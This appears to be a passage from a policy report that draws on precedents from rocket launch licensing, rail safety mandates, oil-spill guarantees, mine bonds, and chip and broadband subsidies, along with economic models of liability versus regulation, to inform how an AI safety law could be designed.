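The possible losses also differ. Doctors can stop prescribing a drug that harms the people who take it, but nobody can recall every copy of a stolen or openly published model, which can harm people who never used it. Releasing a model in stages helps against mistakes that show up among early users, but much less against theft.

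### Rocket launches: one permit for safety and insurance

A commercial launch licence comes closest to the full package that some AI proposals describe, because it combines a safety review with proof of insurance. Congress created the licence in 1984 and added the insurance scheme in 1988. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) administers the licence through its Office of Commercial Space Transportation. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) describes the licensing steps.

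The company first consults the FAA about how it plans to meet the rules, a stage with no time limit. After accepting an application, the FAA has 180 days to approve or deny it, but it can pause this period while it waits for missing information. It examines the danger to people and property on the ground, any problems for national security or foreign policy, the cargo and the effect on the environment. It does not try to ensure that the mission succeeds, so a company may lose its own rocket as long as the public is safe.

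If the FAA misses its deadline, it must notify two congressional committees, but the company still can't launch. The FAA can fine a company up to $100,000 a day for breaking the rules, and in 2024 it proposed a penalty of $633,009 against SpaceX over two launches. It can also suspend or revoke a company's licence, which would be a far greater punishment.

### How the FAA calculates the insurance

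The FAA calculates a "maximum probable loss" for each proposed operation, and the company must carry insurance for that amount or otherwise show that it can pay. The FAA's regulations define this as the greatest loss that is "reasonably expected", which is less than the worst loss imaginable. They include harm to the public if its probability is at least one in ten million, and damage to government property if its probability is at least one in 100,000.

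Suppose a launch has these chances of harming the public:

| Damage of at least | Probability |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| $150 million | 1 in 10 million |
| $2 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

The company must buy $150 million of insurance. If the rocket does $400 million in damage, the insurer pays $150 million and the government may pay the other $250 million. A company that chooses a flight path away from towns should have a lower maximum probable loss, so it can buy less insurance. Being careful therefore saves the company money even if the insurer never inspects the rocket.

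The law limits the required insurance to $500 million for claims by the public and $100 million for damage to government property, or less if the world market doesn't offer that much at a reasonable price. Above the insured amount, the government can cover up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. That is about $3 billion now, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and the April 2023 Starship Mishap*. Under the Price-Anderson Act, by contrast, the nuclear industry's own pool pays for this second layer.

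The government's promise to pay depends on Congress appropriating the money after an accident, according to GAO's *Commercial Space Launches* (2012), a report by Congress's auditors. Congress has also granted the cover only for limited periods, one of which ran out in 2012 and another on 30 September 2025. A company planning a launch several years ahead can't be certain the cover will exist.

The parties to a launch also agree not to sue each other. According to FAA's *Financial Responsibility*, these waivers cover the licence holder, its customers, contractors, crew and passengers, and the US government. The insurance can then go mainly to outsiders, who never agreed to take the risk. An AI statute could copy this for a developer and its computing suppliers, but applying it to ordinary customers would be much less fair because they know little about how the model works.

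The safety and financial record is encouraging. The FAA licensed about 676 launches and re-entries between 1989 and 2023, nearly half of them in the last five years of that period. By the time of the 2023 Starship accident, no accident had produced liability above the required insurance. The record is weaker evidence of whether the FAA calculates large losses correctly, since an event that the FAA puts at one in ten million would probably not happen in 676 attempts even if it were a thousand times more likely.

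Auditors have criticised the calculation. The 2012 report urged the FAA to update its method. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) found that a later FAA evaluation had not fully met Congress's instructions, which included ensuring that the method did not expose taxpayers to too much risk or make companies buy too much insurance. The FAA (2021) acknowledges that the figure's accuracy directly affects the chance that the government will have to pay.

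### Complaints about launch delays

Until 2021, the FAA had separate rules for different kinds of rocket. The agency said some were so detailed that they had become obsolete and others were too general to be clear. It replaced them with a single set, Part 450, which states the safety result a company must achieve and lets the company propose how. All launch licences had to meet the new rules by March 2026.

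The change was supposed to save time, but companies complained that it made licensing slower. Dave Cavossa, who led the Commercial Spaceflight Federation, an industry group, told Congress in 2024 that the consultations before an application had become "an endless back-and-forth process" that lasted years for some companies. He put the cost of licensing at millions of dollars per mission.

The official figures look better, but they leave out the time companies spend in consultations beforehand, so they don't contradict Cavossa. By June 2025 the FAA had issued eight licences under Part 450 and refused one. Only two of the eight had taken longer than 180 days, and Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket got its licence in 114 days.

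Officials blamed the slow reviews on incomplete applications and unfamiliar rockets, and expected reviews to speed up with experience. Flexible rules also make reviews harder, because when a company can devise its own way to meet a standard, the reviewer has to know enough to judge it. An industry advisory committee reported in 2023 that the FAA lacked that expertise and therefore asked companies for much more detail. An AI law that sets broad goals and leaves the methods to developers would probably have the same problem, since qualified reviewers are even scarcer in AI.

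In August 2024 the office had 158 staff, about two-thirds of them working on licences. SpaceX wanted Congress to double the office's funding. Former officials suggested that launch companies pay fees, as drug companies do, but many in the industry argued that fees would burden newcomers. Another proposal was a "chess clock" that would time how long each side held the application, to show who was causing the delay. The clock would cost very little, and an AI statute could include one that starts at the first formal consultation.

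### What carries over from launches

Several features of the launch licence would suit AI. The same authority reviews safety and sets the amount of insurance, so a company doesn't need one institution's approval before starting work with another. One licence can cover many launches of the same family of rockets from several sites, and an AI licence could similarly cover routine updates to a family of models. Part 450 also lets a company submit its application in sections. A similar rule for AI would let a developer finish its security review while the model is still in training.

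Launch companies also get unusual help from governments, which provided 53 percent of the world's launch revenue in 2024. US federal policy requires agencies to use commercial launches where possible, and the office that licenses launches has a legal duty to promote them. Frontier developers depend less on government contracts, but unlike a new rocket company, they can sell existing models while they wait for a licence.

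The insurance calculation carries over least well to AI. Engineers know how much fuel a rocket holds, where it might fall and roughly how many people live there, but no one can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe in that way. Suppose experts put the chance that a model causes $100 billion in damage somewhere between one in a thousand and one in a billion. Under the one-in-ten-million rule, the higher estimate would require the developer to insure for the full $100 billion, while the lower one would require no insurance against the catastrophe.

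A $500 million cap would make the premium affordable, but nearly every frontier model might have a maximum probable loss above the cap. A careful developer and a careless one would then have to buy the same amount of cover, so the calculation would have no effect on their behaviour. After a $100 billion accident, the insurance and $3 billion of federal cover would together pay 3.5 percent of the damage.

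Federal cover would also be harder to justify for AI. Under two space treaties, the United States is liable for damage its companies' launches do to other countries, so the government already carried part of this risk before it promised to help pay. No similar treaty makes it responsible for American AI models, so Congress would be taking on a new liability for an industry whose largest companies can borrow billions.

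## Deadlines, bonds and conditional money: trains, tankers, mines, chips and broadband

Reactors, medicines and rockets all need approval before use. Congress has also imposed complicated duties by setting deadlines, demanding financial guarantees or attaching conditions to public money. Many of the companies affected were already operating, so a badly designed duty could interrupt services that people relied on.

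### Train control: a deadline ahead of the technology

In September 2008, a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. A month later, Congress gave railways until 31 December 2015 to install positive train control on main lines that carried passengers or the most poisonous cargoes. The system slows or stops a train automatically if its driver misses a signal, goes too fast or enters a work zone.

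The seven-year deadline was hard to meet, even though federal accident investigators had been recommending such a system since 1969. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) explains that the system needed more than 20 major components, including radios, on-board computers and trackside units. Some of them existed in 2008, but nobody had designed or tested them to work with so many others. Four months before the deadline, 20 of the 29 railways GAO interviewed expected to finish between one and five years late, and three more couldn't give a date. The head of the commuter railways' trade association called it "never a realistic deadline", according to Metro Magazine's *FRA report finds most railroads will miss PTC deadline*.

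Only two companies made the central servers and only two made the on-board computers, and some railways complained that these suppliers concentrated on their largest customers. One small railway couldn't get suppliers to return its calls until a big railway intervened. A commuter line reported that some of its costs had tripled. AI developers could similarly end up competing for a few qualified auditors, and a company that had just crossed the legal threshold would probably be served last.

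The systems also had to be compatible, because American railways often run trains on each other's tracks. One large freight company had to work out which of the 260 other railways using its track needed the equipment. A railway could finish its own installation and still have to wait for the railways it shared track with. Of the five railways that expected to meet the deadline, four had avoided the system that the biggest freight companies were developing together.

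Setting up radio networks caused further delays. In April 2015, more than half of the commuter railways still lacked the frequencies they needed. Freight railways had put up about 10,000 radio poles without the environmental and historical reviews that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must conduct, which include consulting Native American tribes. In 2013 the FCC asked them to stop building. They agreed on a quicker procedure in 2014, but the railways said they had lost at least a year. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which ran the mandate, had not anticipated these problems. Someone drafting an AI mandate should therefore check whether any duty depends on another agency's permission. Evaluators who test a model's knowledge of weapons, for example, may need security clearances, which can take months.

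The FRA was short of people too. It had 13 staff to give railways technical support, and a railway's safety plan could exceed 5,000 pages. The first plan took about seven months to review. If 30 railways had each submitted one that long, each of the 13 staff would have had about 11,500 pages to read. The agency planned to borrow staff and hire contractors, but two large railways complained that the contractors didn't know the subject.

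Some railways tried to save time by installing hardware before the software was finished. One small railway then found thousands of defects. Laboratory tests of the on-board software also uncovered two faults serious enough to suspend trials on working trains. A deadline can make a safety programme less safe if it pushes companies into doing the work in the wrong order.

### Extending the deadline

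The FRA could fine a railway up to $25,000 for wilfully failing to finish a section of track. The railways made a more alarming threat, warning that they would probably have to shut major lines unless Congress acted that autumn, according to Metro Magazine's *GAO rail operators years behind schedule implementing PTC*. Running trains without the system after the deadline would have been illegal, and some companies feared greater liability if a train crashed.

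In October 2015 Congress gave way and moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railways that had met certain conditions, such as installing all their hardware and obtaining their radio frequencies. Only three of the 29 railways had asked for this combination of general and individual extensions. Nine had wanted case-by-case extensions, and fourteen had wanted the same extension for everyone, partly because a railway that finished early might suffer breakdowns while its competitors ran normally.

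The individual milestones fixed a weakness in the original law. GAO found that the FRA had relied on annual reports that often left out the problems railways were having. In 2010, according to its record of recommendations, GAO had already asked for an analysis of the risk that railways would miss the deadline. With five years' notice, Congress could have granted the extra time without a last-minute rush. An AI statute could require progress reports from the start and let the authority extend a deadline for a developer that had done its part but was waiting for a supplier.

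The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that the system was working on all 57,536 required route miles, two days before the final deadline and five years after the original one. But the Amtrak Office of Inspector General's *Safety and Security* (2020) had found that month that Amtrak, the national passenger railway, couldn't fully measure the system's reliability.

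In 2015 the industry expected to spend more than $12.5 billion, excluding the smaller freight railways. Its later estimates were nearer $15 billion. The largest freight companies didn't complain of a lack of money, but one small railway's $32 million bill equalled ten years of its capital projects. Five of the 13 commuter railways said money was limited and thought work such as bridge repairs should come first. One that expected to meet the 2015 deadline had emptied its capital budget and could keep running safely only because the state paid for other urgent work.

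In December 2017, two years after the original deadline, an Amtrak train took a curve in Washington State far too fast and derailed, killing three people. Investigators concluded that positive train control would have prevented the accident. The programme did eventually work, so the deadline was useful for making companies start, though it was a poor guide to when they would finish.

### Tankers: the insurers who said no

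In March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled more than 11 million gallons of oil into Alaskan waters. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made shipowners prove they could pay for a spill and gradually banned tankers without double hulls.

A certificate of financial responsibility served as proof of ability to pay. The Coast Guard could keep a ship without one out of American waters, so the certificate was a conditional duty with a severe sanction. A tanker of more than 3,000 gross tons needed cover of $1,200 a ton, or $10 million if that was more. A 100,000-ton ship therefore needed $120 million.

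Most tankers already had pollution insurance from protection and indemnity clubs, which are mutual insurers owned by shipowners. But the clubs refused to issue the guarantees the certificate required, because a victim could sue the guarantor directly, and the guarantor would have to pay even if the shipowner had lied to it or gone bankrupt. The clubs also feared unlimited liability. The Coast Guard replied that the law capped a guarantor's liability at the amount it had guaranteed.

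The Coast Guard published its rule in July 1994, and tankers had until 28 December to comply. Oil & Gas Journal's *Deadline Near for Compliance with U.S. Oil Spill Liability Rule* (1994) reported that people in the industry were calling the feared collapse in oil imports a "train wreck". It also reported that Representative Jack Fields had heard insurance could cost $1 million a voyage. The American Petroleum Institute said it was unclear how two-thirds of tanker capacity could comply.

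Tankers kept coming to the United States. Two new insurers, Shoreline and First Line, sold the guarantees, while the clubs went on insuring the spills. One club, West of England, told its members in *OPA 90* (1994), a notice issued just before the deadline, that it would not become a guarantor but that its managers would help those who wanted to keep trading with the United States.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Federal Requirements for Vessels to Obtain Evidence of Financial Responsibility* (1997) records a hearing held eighteen months later on the rule's results. Chris Horrocks of the International Chamber of Shipping, which had opposed the rule, conceded that there had been no disaster and no obvious increase in costs for American consumers. The actual cost was about $70 million, 84 percent below the Coast Guard's worst-case estimate of $450 million a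 year.

A legislator should therefore be sceptical when an industry says that nobody will insure it. The shipowners, who owned the clubs, had a reason to make the problem sound insoluble. The Coast Guard's commandant said that some people in the industry thought only a crisis would make Congress change the law. Once the rule was final, investors stood to gain from solving the problem.

However, Shoreline and First Line had an easier job than a new AI insurer would. They required their customers to belong to a club, an established insurer with up to $700 million of pollution cover, which would usually pay claims first. They could also study decades of oil spills. An AI insurer would have no such record, and far less existing cover would pay out before its own.

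### What the guarantee cost and bought

Critics called the certificate a waste because the clubs normally paid. John Gallagher, who had managed responses to about 100 spills, told the hearing that he knew of no case in which one of the new guarantors had helped to pay. Daniel Sheehan, who ran the Coast Guard's pollution fund office, cited a barge spill off Rhode Island in January 1996, after which the guarantor promptly paid for the clean-up and opened a claims office. That guarantor was an older insurer that specialised in barges, many of which had no club insurance. The guarantee therefore mattered most to victims of spills by companies outside the clubs.

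The guarantees cost some companies more than others. OMI Petrolink, a $50 million company that unloaded large tankers at sea, paid more than $1 million for them in 1995 and blamed them for a substantial part of its losses that year. Its main rival was rich enough to insure itself, so it avoided the premiums. An AI law that accepted self-insurance would give companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft the same advantage over a smaller developer like Tern Labs.

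Making guarantors pay even when a customer has lied is also expensive. The barge insurer's president described an owner who declares a simple deck barge and pays a premium of $100 or $200. If it is really an oil barge and breaks in half, the insurer may owe $10 million. The rule protects victims, who had no part in the lie. But if an AI statute copied it, insurers would need the right to inspect the developer's models and records, because they couldn't rely on its answers to a questionnaire.

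The premiums did at least reward safer ships. One draft tariff ranged from 76 cents per ton of carrying capacity for the oldest crude-oil tankers to 19 cents for new double-hulled ships with cleaner cargoes. Insurers could offer that discount because a ship's age and structure are easy to check, but nobody has yet found an equally simple sign that an AI model is safe.

### Double hulls and the fall in spills

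The double-hull rule required new tankers to have double hulls and set retirement dates for existing single-hulled ones according to their size and age. Compulsory retirements began in 1995, and the last single-hulled tankers had to stop carrying oil by 1 January 2015, according to NOAA's *A Final Farewell to Oil Tankers with Single Hulls* (2014). This gave owners time to replace ships as they wore out. The barge industry's association later said the phase-out had let owners plan billions of dollars of investment, according to WorkBoat's *AWO says single hull phaseout was a success*.

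The technology already existed in 1990, when 4 percent of the world's tankers had double hulls. A 1998 review by the National Academies estimated that a double-hulled tanker cost 9 to 17 percent more to build. Replacing the world's single-hulled tankers and running the new ones for 20 years would cost about $30 billion extra, or 10 cents per barrel of oil carried.

But the rule specified a feature of the ship, and some designs met it without being as safe as legislators had expected. Double-hulled ships with a single tank across their whole width would release about twice as much oil in an accident, on average, as those with divided tanks. Four of the 19 double-hulled designs the reviewers examined could become unstable during loading or unloading. The reviewers recommended performance standards instead, which would require designers to show how much oil an accident would release. AI legislators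 face the same choice between requiring a particular safeguard, such as a filter that blocks questions about weapons, and requiring evidence that people can't get the dangerous answers.

Tanker spills fell after the Act, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the starting year. Tankers spilled about 4.98 million gallons in American waters in 1990 and 608,000 gallons in 2000, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Petroleum Oil Spills Impacting Navigable U.S. Waterways* (2012), a drop of 88 percent. However, 1990 was an unusually bad year. Measured from 1985, when tankers spilled 732,000 gallons, the drop is only 17 percent.

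Double hulls can't explain the early improvement. The National Academies point out that most of the fall between 1991 and 1995 happened before the first compulsory retirements in 1995. They credit several other changes, including stricter inspections by ports and customers, and owners' greater fear of the cost of a spill. The Act's liability and financial responsibility rules contributed to that fear.

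Homan and Steiner tried to separate the causes of the decline in spills using data from 1976 to 2004 (*OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, 2008). Spills were already declining before the Act, so they adjusted for the amount of oil carried, the number and size of tankers, the price of oil and the cost of ship repairs. They found that the Act's liability rules and the spread of double hulls each had a statistically significant effect in reducing the number of spills. This is useful evidence, but their measure of liability only distinguished the years before 1991 from the years after, so it would also pick up any other change around that time. They also had to use figures for the world's tanker fleet because American ones were incomplete.

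The long-term result has been a large drop in spills, from 6.4 million gallons across all vessels in 1990 to about 108,000 in 2011, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Freight Facts and Figures 2013* (2013). Tanker spills are now so rare in the United States that experienced responders are retiring without experienced successors, according to Marine Link's *Tanker Spills and Preserving OPA 90 Experience* (2023). An AI authority that prevented accidents for decades would also need to keep its emergency staff in practice.

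### Coal mines: companies that vouched for themselves

Before a company can get a permit to mine coal on the surface, a 1977 law requires it to guarantee that it will restore the land. If the company disappears, the state uses the guarantee to pay someone else to do the work. The company can post cash or buy a surety bond, which is an insurer's promise to pay. In many states it could instead offer a self-bond, which is little more than its own promise to pay.

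Regulators accepted self-bonds only from companies that passed a financial test, such as having a good credit rating, or a net worth of at least $10 million and limited debts. Companies liked self-bonding because they paid no premium and locked up no cash. It worked as long as coal was profitable.

Then demand for coal fell. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, three of the country's largest producers, went bankrupt between August 2015 and April 2016. Together they had about $2 billion of self-bonds. The financial tests had failed to give enough warning, partly because they relied on past accounts. A company could also offer the guarantee of a subsidiary whose accounts looked healthier than its parent's.

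If regulators require better security only once a company is in financial trouble, the company can't provide it. In May 2015, Wyoming decided that Alpha no longer qualified for self-bonding and gave it 90 days to replace $411 million of self-bonds. A surety company would want substantial collateral from a customer in such poor financial condition. Alpha filed for bankruptcy before the 90 days were up.

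Wyoming then had to negotiate in bankruptcy court, where it accepted a priority claim of $61 million against Alpha, 15 percent of the self-bonds, and a similar agreement with Arch for $75 million out of $486 million. The states were lucky that the big companies kept mining and restoring land during bankruptcy, and that Arch and Peabody replaced their self-bonds with outside guarantees when they emerged. So the guarantee failed, but the public did not have to pay the full $2 billion. In 2018, Congress's auditors recommended that Congress consider abolishing self-bonds.

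Self-insurance is riskier for AI than for coal mining. A serious AI accident could create huge claims and destroy the developer's value on the same day, because customers might leave and the government might suspend the developer's models. A fall in coal prices, by contrast, didn't create the damage that the mines had to repair. If investors lost confidence in the AI industry, several self-insured developers could weaken at the same time. A statute that accepts a developer's own assets as proof that it can pay claims should at least require it to keep cash or government bonds in a separate account that its other creditors can't reach. Shares in the developer or its competitors would be nearly worthless as security.

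### Chip grants and the "everything bagel"

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion in subsidies for semiconductor factories. The Act required recipients' construction contractors to pay locally prevailing wages and restricted recipients' expansion in China for ten years. Companies could avoid these conditions by refusing the money.

The Commerce Department added more conditions when it invited applications in February 2023. A company that wanted over $150 million had to explain how its workers would get child care and had to agree to share unexpectedly high profits with the government. Officials also asked about training, small suppliers, environmental plans and share buybacks, and they encouraged agreements with construction unions.

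Ezra Klein, a columnist at the New York Times, called this habit "everything-bagel liberalism" in April 2023. He argued that each extra goal might be reasonable but that together they could stop a programme from achieving its main one. He compared the chip subsidies with affordable housing in San Francisco, where one building that used private money to avoid the usual public requirements took about three years and cost less than $400,000 per flat. Similar projects took around twice as long and cost far more. The comparison is suggestive, but it relies on a single building, which may have had advantages other than private financing.

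The department replied that child care was a way to find enough workers. Factories and building sites had trouble recruiting, and many women couldn't take the jobs without child care. Companies also seem to have found the conditions tolerable, since makers of the most advanced chips asked for more than $70 billion when the department planned to spend only $28 billion on them.

Officials took more than six months to publish the first application rules. The first preliminary award came in December 2023 and the first final award in September 2024, 25 months after the law. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, waited seven months between its preliminary and final awards. During such periods, officials checked companies' finances and negotiated contracts for billions of dollars. Some of that work concerned the extra conditions, but the published dates don't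 show how much. A subsidy of this size without those conditions would also have needed careful negotiation.

Environmental law also complicated the programme, because a federal grant could require a review that a privately funded factory would avoid. Congress exempted many of the projects in October 2024, after officials had spent two years on the programme.

Child care plans had little to do with the factories' problems. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021, before the Act, and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it announced a one-year delay because it couldn't find enough skilled workers, but it still started production in late 2024. Intel had promised chips from Ohio in 2025. In February 2025 it postponed the first factory to 2030 or 2031, citing customer demand and the need to manage spending.

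Conditions attached to money can also change after companies have accepted them. In August 2025, the Trump administration converted Intel's unpaid grants into part of a government stake of about 10 percent in the company. An AI developer that relied on a conditional subsidy would risk similar renegotiation. Klein's criticism also suggests that AI legislators should test each condition by asking whether the public would be less safe without it. Whistleblower protection passes this test because employees may be the first to notice a dangerous model. A child care requirement would be hard to defend on those grounds, however useful it is.

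### Broadband: where four years went

The strongest example for Klein's side is the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme. Congress gave it $42.45 billion in November 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. By the end of 2024 it had not connected any homes.

States had to pass the money on to internet providers, and the federal rules attached many conditions. Providers had to offer a low-cost plan and describe their labour practices, their preparations for extreme weather and their use of American materials. States had to favour fibre-optic cable. In a widely shared interview in March 2025, Klein took the comedian Jon Stewart through the programme's 14 steps, which only three of the 56 states and territories had completed.

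But much of the delay came from steps that had nothing to do with labour or climate:

| Period | Main work | Length |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 to May 2022 | Federal officials write the rules | 6 months |
| May 2022 to June 2023 | The FCC maps who lacks service, and officials divide the money | 13 months |
| June to December 2023 | States write their initial plans | 6 months |
| December 2023 to November 2024 | Federal officials review and approve the plans | 11 months |
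| November 2024 to June 2025 | States choose providers; three finish | 7 months |
| June to November 2025 | New rules, new bids and the first approvals under them | 5 months |

The map alone delayed the allocation by about a year. Congress had good reason to require it, because the old maps counted a whole area as served if one home in it could get broadband. Defenders of the programme also pointed to an earlier subsidy auction, which the FCC held in 2020. Two of the biggest winners, with about $2.2 billion of the $9.2 billion awarded, lost their subsidies in 2022 because the FCC doubted that they could deliver, so it was natural to do more checking before the award this time.

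Some conditions did cause delay. Federal officials wanted states to specify a price for the low-cost plan, although the law barred those officials from regulating broadband rates. Virginia's dispute with them over this helped delay its plan until July 2024. The 11-month review also took longer because officials had so many requirements to check. The table doesn't show how much of the review time was due to those requirements rather than ordinary slowness, but even if conditions caused all of it, they would account for less than a quarter of the four years.

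In June 2025, the Trump administration removed most of the labour and climate conditions and the preference for fibre. It also made every state hold another round of bidding, including the three that had already finished. The changes greatly reduced the expected cost of the subsidies but delayed construction again. A legislator who wants fewer conditions should remove them before applicants start work.

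BEAD also created the kind of problem for small providers that an insurance requirement would create for Tern Labs. A provider originally had to obtain a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay, for 25 percent of its grant, and normally had to contribute at least 25 percent of the project's cost. For a $20 million project with a $15 million grant, that meant a $3.75 million letter of credit and a $5 million contribution. Banks often want cash as security for such a letter, so a small provider might have to find $8.75 million before it could use the grant. After small providers and local governments complained, officials allowed alternatives in November 2023, including performance bonds and letters of credit that shrank as the provider completed the work. An AI law could likewise reduce a developer's bond each time the developer passed a safety review.

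### The five programmes compared

The Oil Pollution Act has two rows because its guarantees and its double hulls had different deadlines.

| Programme | Did the technology exist at the start? | Who paid | Original date | Actual date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive train control | Only in parts that nobody had made to work together | Railways, with public money for some commuter lines | 31 December 2015 | 29 December 2020 | Works on all required lines, at a cost of roughly $15 billion |
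| Tanker guarantees | Yes, but new guarantors had to enter the market | Shipowners | 28 December 1994 | 28 December 1994 | No disruption; about $70 million a year |
| Double hulls | Yes | Shipowners, and oil buyers through freight prices | In stages from 1995 to 2015 | 1 January 2015 | Far fewer spills, for which the Act deserves part of the credit |
| Coal-mine bonds | Yes | Mining companies, though self-bonded ones set nothing aside | Before mining | Large self-bonds replaced only after the bankruptcies of 2015 and 2016 | States secured about 15 percent of Alpha's and Arch's self-bonds in Wyoming |
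| CHIPS grants | Yes, though the most advanced production was abroad | Taxpayers and chip companies | 2024 for TSMC in Arizona; 2025 for Intel in Ohio | Late 2024 for TSMC; 2030 or 2031 now planned for Intel | More than $30 billion in final awards by January 2025; mixed results at the factories |
| BEAD | Yes | Taxpayers and internet providers | No national completion date; providers have four years to build after their grants | First approvals under the revised rules in November 2025 | No homes connected in the first three years |

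## Fitting the parts together and putting them in order

The railways had many of the parts for train control years before they had a working system, because the parts depended on each other. The duties in a safety package can also depend on each other, so a drafter has to decide which ones belong together and which must come first.

### When a rule and a lawsuit work better together

Even without a safety package, a developer may have to pay damages for the harm it causes. A new rule therefore adds to liability, and sometimes one of the two makes the other redundant. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, bases the choice between them on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Liability costs less to run because courts act only after an accident, whereas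 regulators have to check everyone all the time.

His mathematical model takes the earlier formula for a developer's spending on care, with *H* for the harm and *A* for its assets, and adds the chance *q* that anyone sues. A company then minimises

*x + p(x)·q·min(H, A)*.

This makes it spend too little if *q* is below 1 or *A* is below *H*. A regulator can order a minimum level of spending, but doesn't know how much harm each company could do, so it has to set the same minimum for all. Safer companies then spend too much and riskier ones too little. If the law uses both methods, each company spends the regulator's minimum or the amount that the risk of a lawsuit justifies, whichever is larger.

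Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, works through an example in which the possible harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000. Without liability, the best minimum is $86.12 per company. With liability, it depends on the companies' assets and the chance of a lawsuit:

| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Best minimum | Companies that the minimum affects |
|---|---|---|---|
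| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that could do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that could do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All |

The minimum can be lower in the top two rows because riskier companies already spend more than the minimum to avoid paying damages. In the bottom row, liability is too weak to make even the riskiest company exceed the minimum, so liability adds nothing to safety.

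A trillion-dollar AI catastrophe probably belongs in the bottom row. In the earlier example, a developer with $50 billion in assets would spend $179 million on care when it should spend $611 million. If victims had only an even chance of winning in court, it would spend $79 million. If a law required it to spend $300 million, liability would no longer affect its precautions against that catastrophe, though it would still matter for compensating victims. Even if the developer were certain to have to pay, it would need about $115 billion at stake before liability made it spend more than the law required.

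The threat of damages may work well by itself for smaller accidents that a developer can easily pay for and victims can easily trace. The advance rules in a package should therefore focus on harm that is too large to pay for or too hard to trace. They are also useful where officials know more than developers, for example about weapons. In Shavell's top row, the best minimum rises from $70 to $81 when companies underestimate the possible harm by $10,000, but no minimum is needed when they overestimate it by the same amount, because they already take more than enough care.

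In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that developers who volunteer for certification by a government-authorised private body be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. This would give developers a strong incentive to volunteer. But certified developers would have less reason to do more than the certifier required, so the requirements would have to be stricter. Ball proposes safeguards against certifiers competing to be lenient. Even so, a weak standard would do more damage under his scheme than under a law that left liability in place.

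### When the law is vague

Uncertainty about the legal standard of care is another reason to combine rules with liability, even if companies can pay and victims always sue. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if a court decides that it took too little care, so it has to guess how much care the court will require. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) shows that companies take too little care when the standard is very uncertain and too much when it is nearly certain.

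Suppose Tern Labs, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, expects its models to do $20 million of accidental damage a year and has a 50 percent chance of losing in court. A $1 million precaution would reduce the damage to $18.5 million, so Tern ought to buy it. But if the law is so vague that the precaution cuts the chance of losing only to 49 percent, Tern's expected bill falls from $10 million to about $9.07 million. That saves $935,000, less than the precaution's price, so Tern doesn't buy it. If the law is clear enough that the precaution cuts the chance to 10 percent, Tern saves $8.15 million. It would then buy the precaution even at a price of $5 million, far more than the $1.5 million of damage it prevents.

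A safety rule can solve the problem of vagueness without requiring the precaution. Suppose the rule sets a minimum that rules out the most lenient fifth of the standards a court might apply. Tern's chance of losing in court is then 62.5 percent without the precaution and 61.25 percent with it. The precaution now saves Tern $1.17 million, so Tern buys it. Kolstad and colleagues conclude that when rules and liability work together, the rule should usually demand less than the ideal level of care. When the law is already clear, a rule only adds to the excess precaution.

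Courts have hardly begun to decide what counts as reasonable care at a frontier developer, so vagueness is currently the more likely problem. But the result depends on courts treating the rule as a minimum. If the statute made compliance a complete defence, developers would have little reason to do more than it required. Drafters who want the benefits of both the rule and liability should state that compliance does not excuse a developer from liability.

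Advance duties can also support or duplicate each other. One way to tell is to consider how removing one would affect the rest. A compliance auditor has nothing to check without a safety framework, and an insurer has less evidence for setting premiums without incident reports. But removing a posted bond would change little if insurance already covered the same loss. An IVO's assessment and a government licence review also overlap if both examine the same evidence.

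### The chance of meeting every condition

Even duties that belong together need not all be conditions of release. Suppose a developer must meet six conditions before it can release a model. Each is 90 percent likely to be met on time, and they are independent, meaning that a delay in one makes a delay in another no more likely. The chance that all six are on time is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.53,

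or 53 percent. With ten conditions, it is 35 percent. For a 90 percent chance of meeting all six, each would have to be 98.3 percent likely. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* warns project managers about the same effect. If two lines of work each have a 60 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is only 36 percent.

If the six duties were independent requirements with separate penalties, the developer would meet an average of 5.4 of them on time and could still release its model. The calculation is therefore a much stronger argument against making every duty a condition of release than against having six duties.

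The Pressman–Wildavsky model used this kind of calculation, and it made the success of any federal programme look like a paradox because so many people had to approve each one. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, objected that the model's probabilities had no empirical basis and that it fitted only one special case of how programmes work. The 90 percent used here is also an assumption. People also keep trying after they miss a deadline. If each late condition has another 90 percent chance of being met within three months, the chance that all six are met by then is 94 percent.

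Conditions often share a cause of delay, such as a shortage of auditors. If there is a 5 percent chance of a shortage that delays all six conditions, and each is still 90 percent likely to be on time overall, the chance that all six are on time rises to 69 percent. If they were always on time or late together, it would be 90 percent. But the chance that all six are late also rises, from one in a million to at least one in 20. The same shortage could delay every developer at once, so a drafter should look for shared causes first. Training more auditors might prevent delays to several conditions.

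The slowest condition determines when the developer can start. Suppose work on six conditions begins on the same day, and each is equally likely to take any time from four to eight months, independently of the others. Each takes six months on average, but the last to finish takes about 7.4. The chance that all six finish within six months is less than 2 percent. If a company is still waiting for an insurer, finishing its framework sooner won't let it start earlier.

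### A circle of requirements

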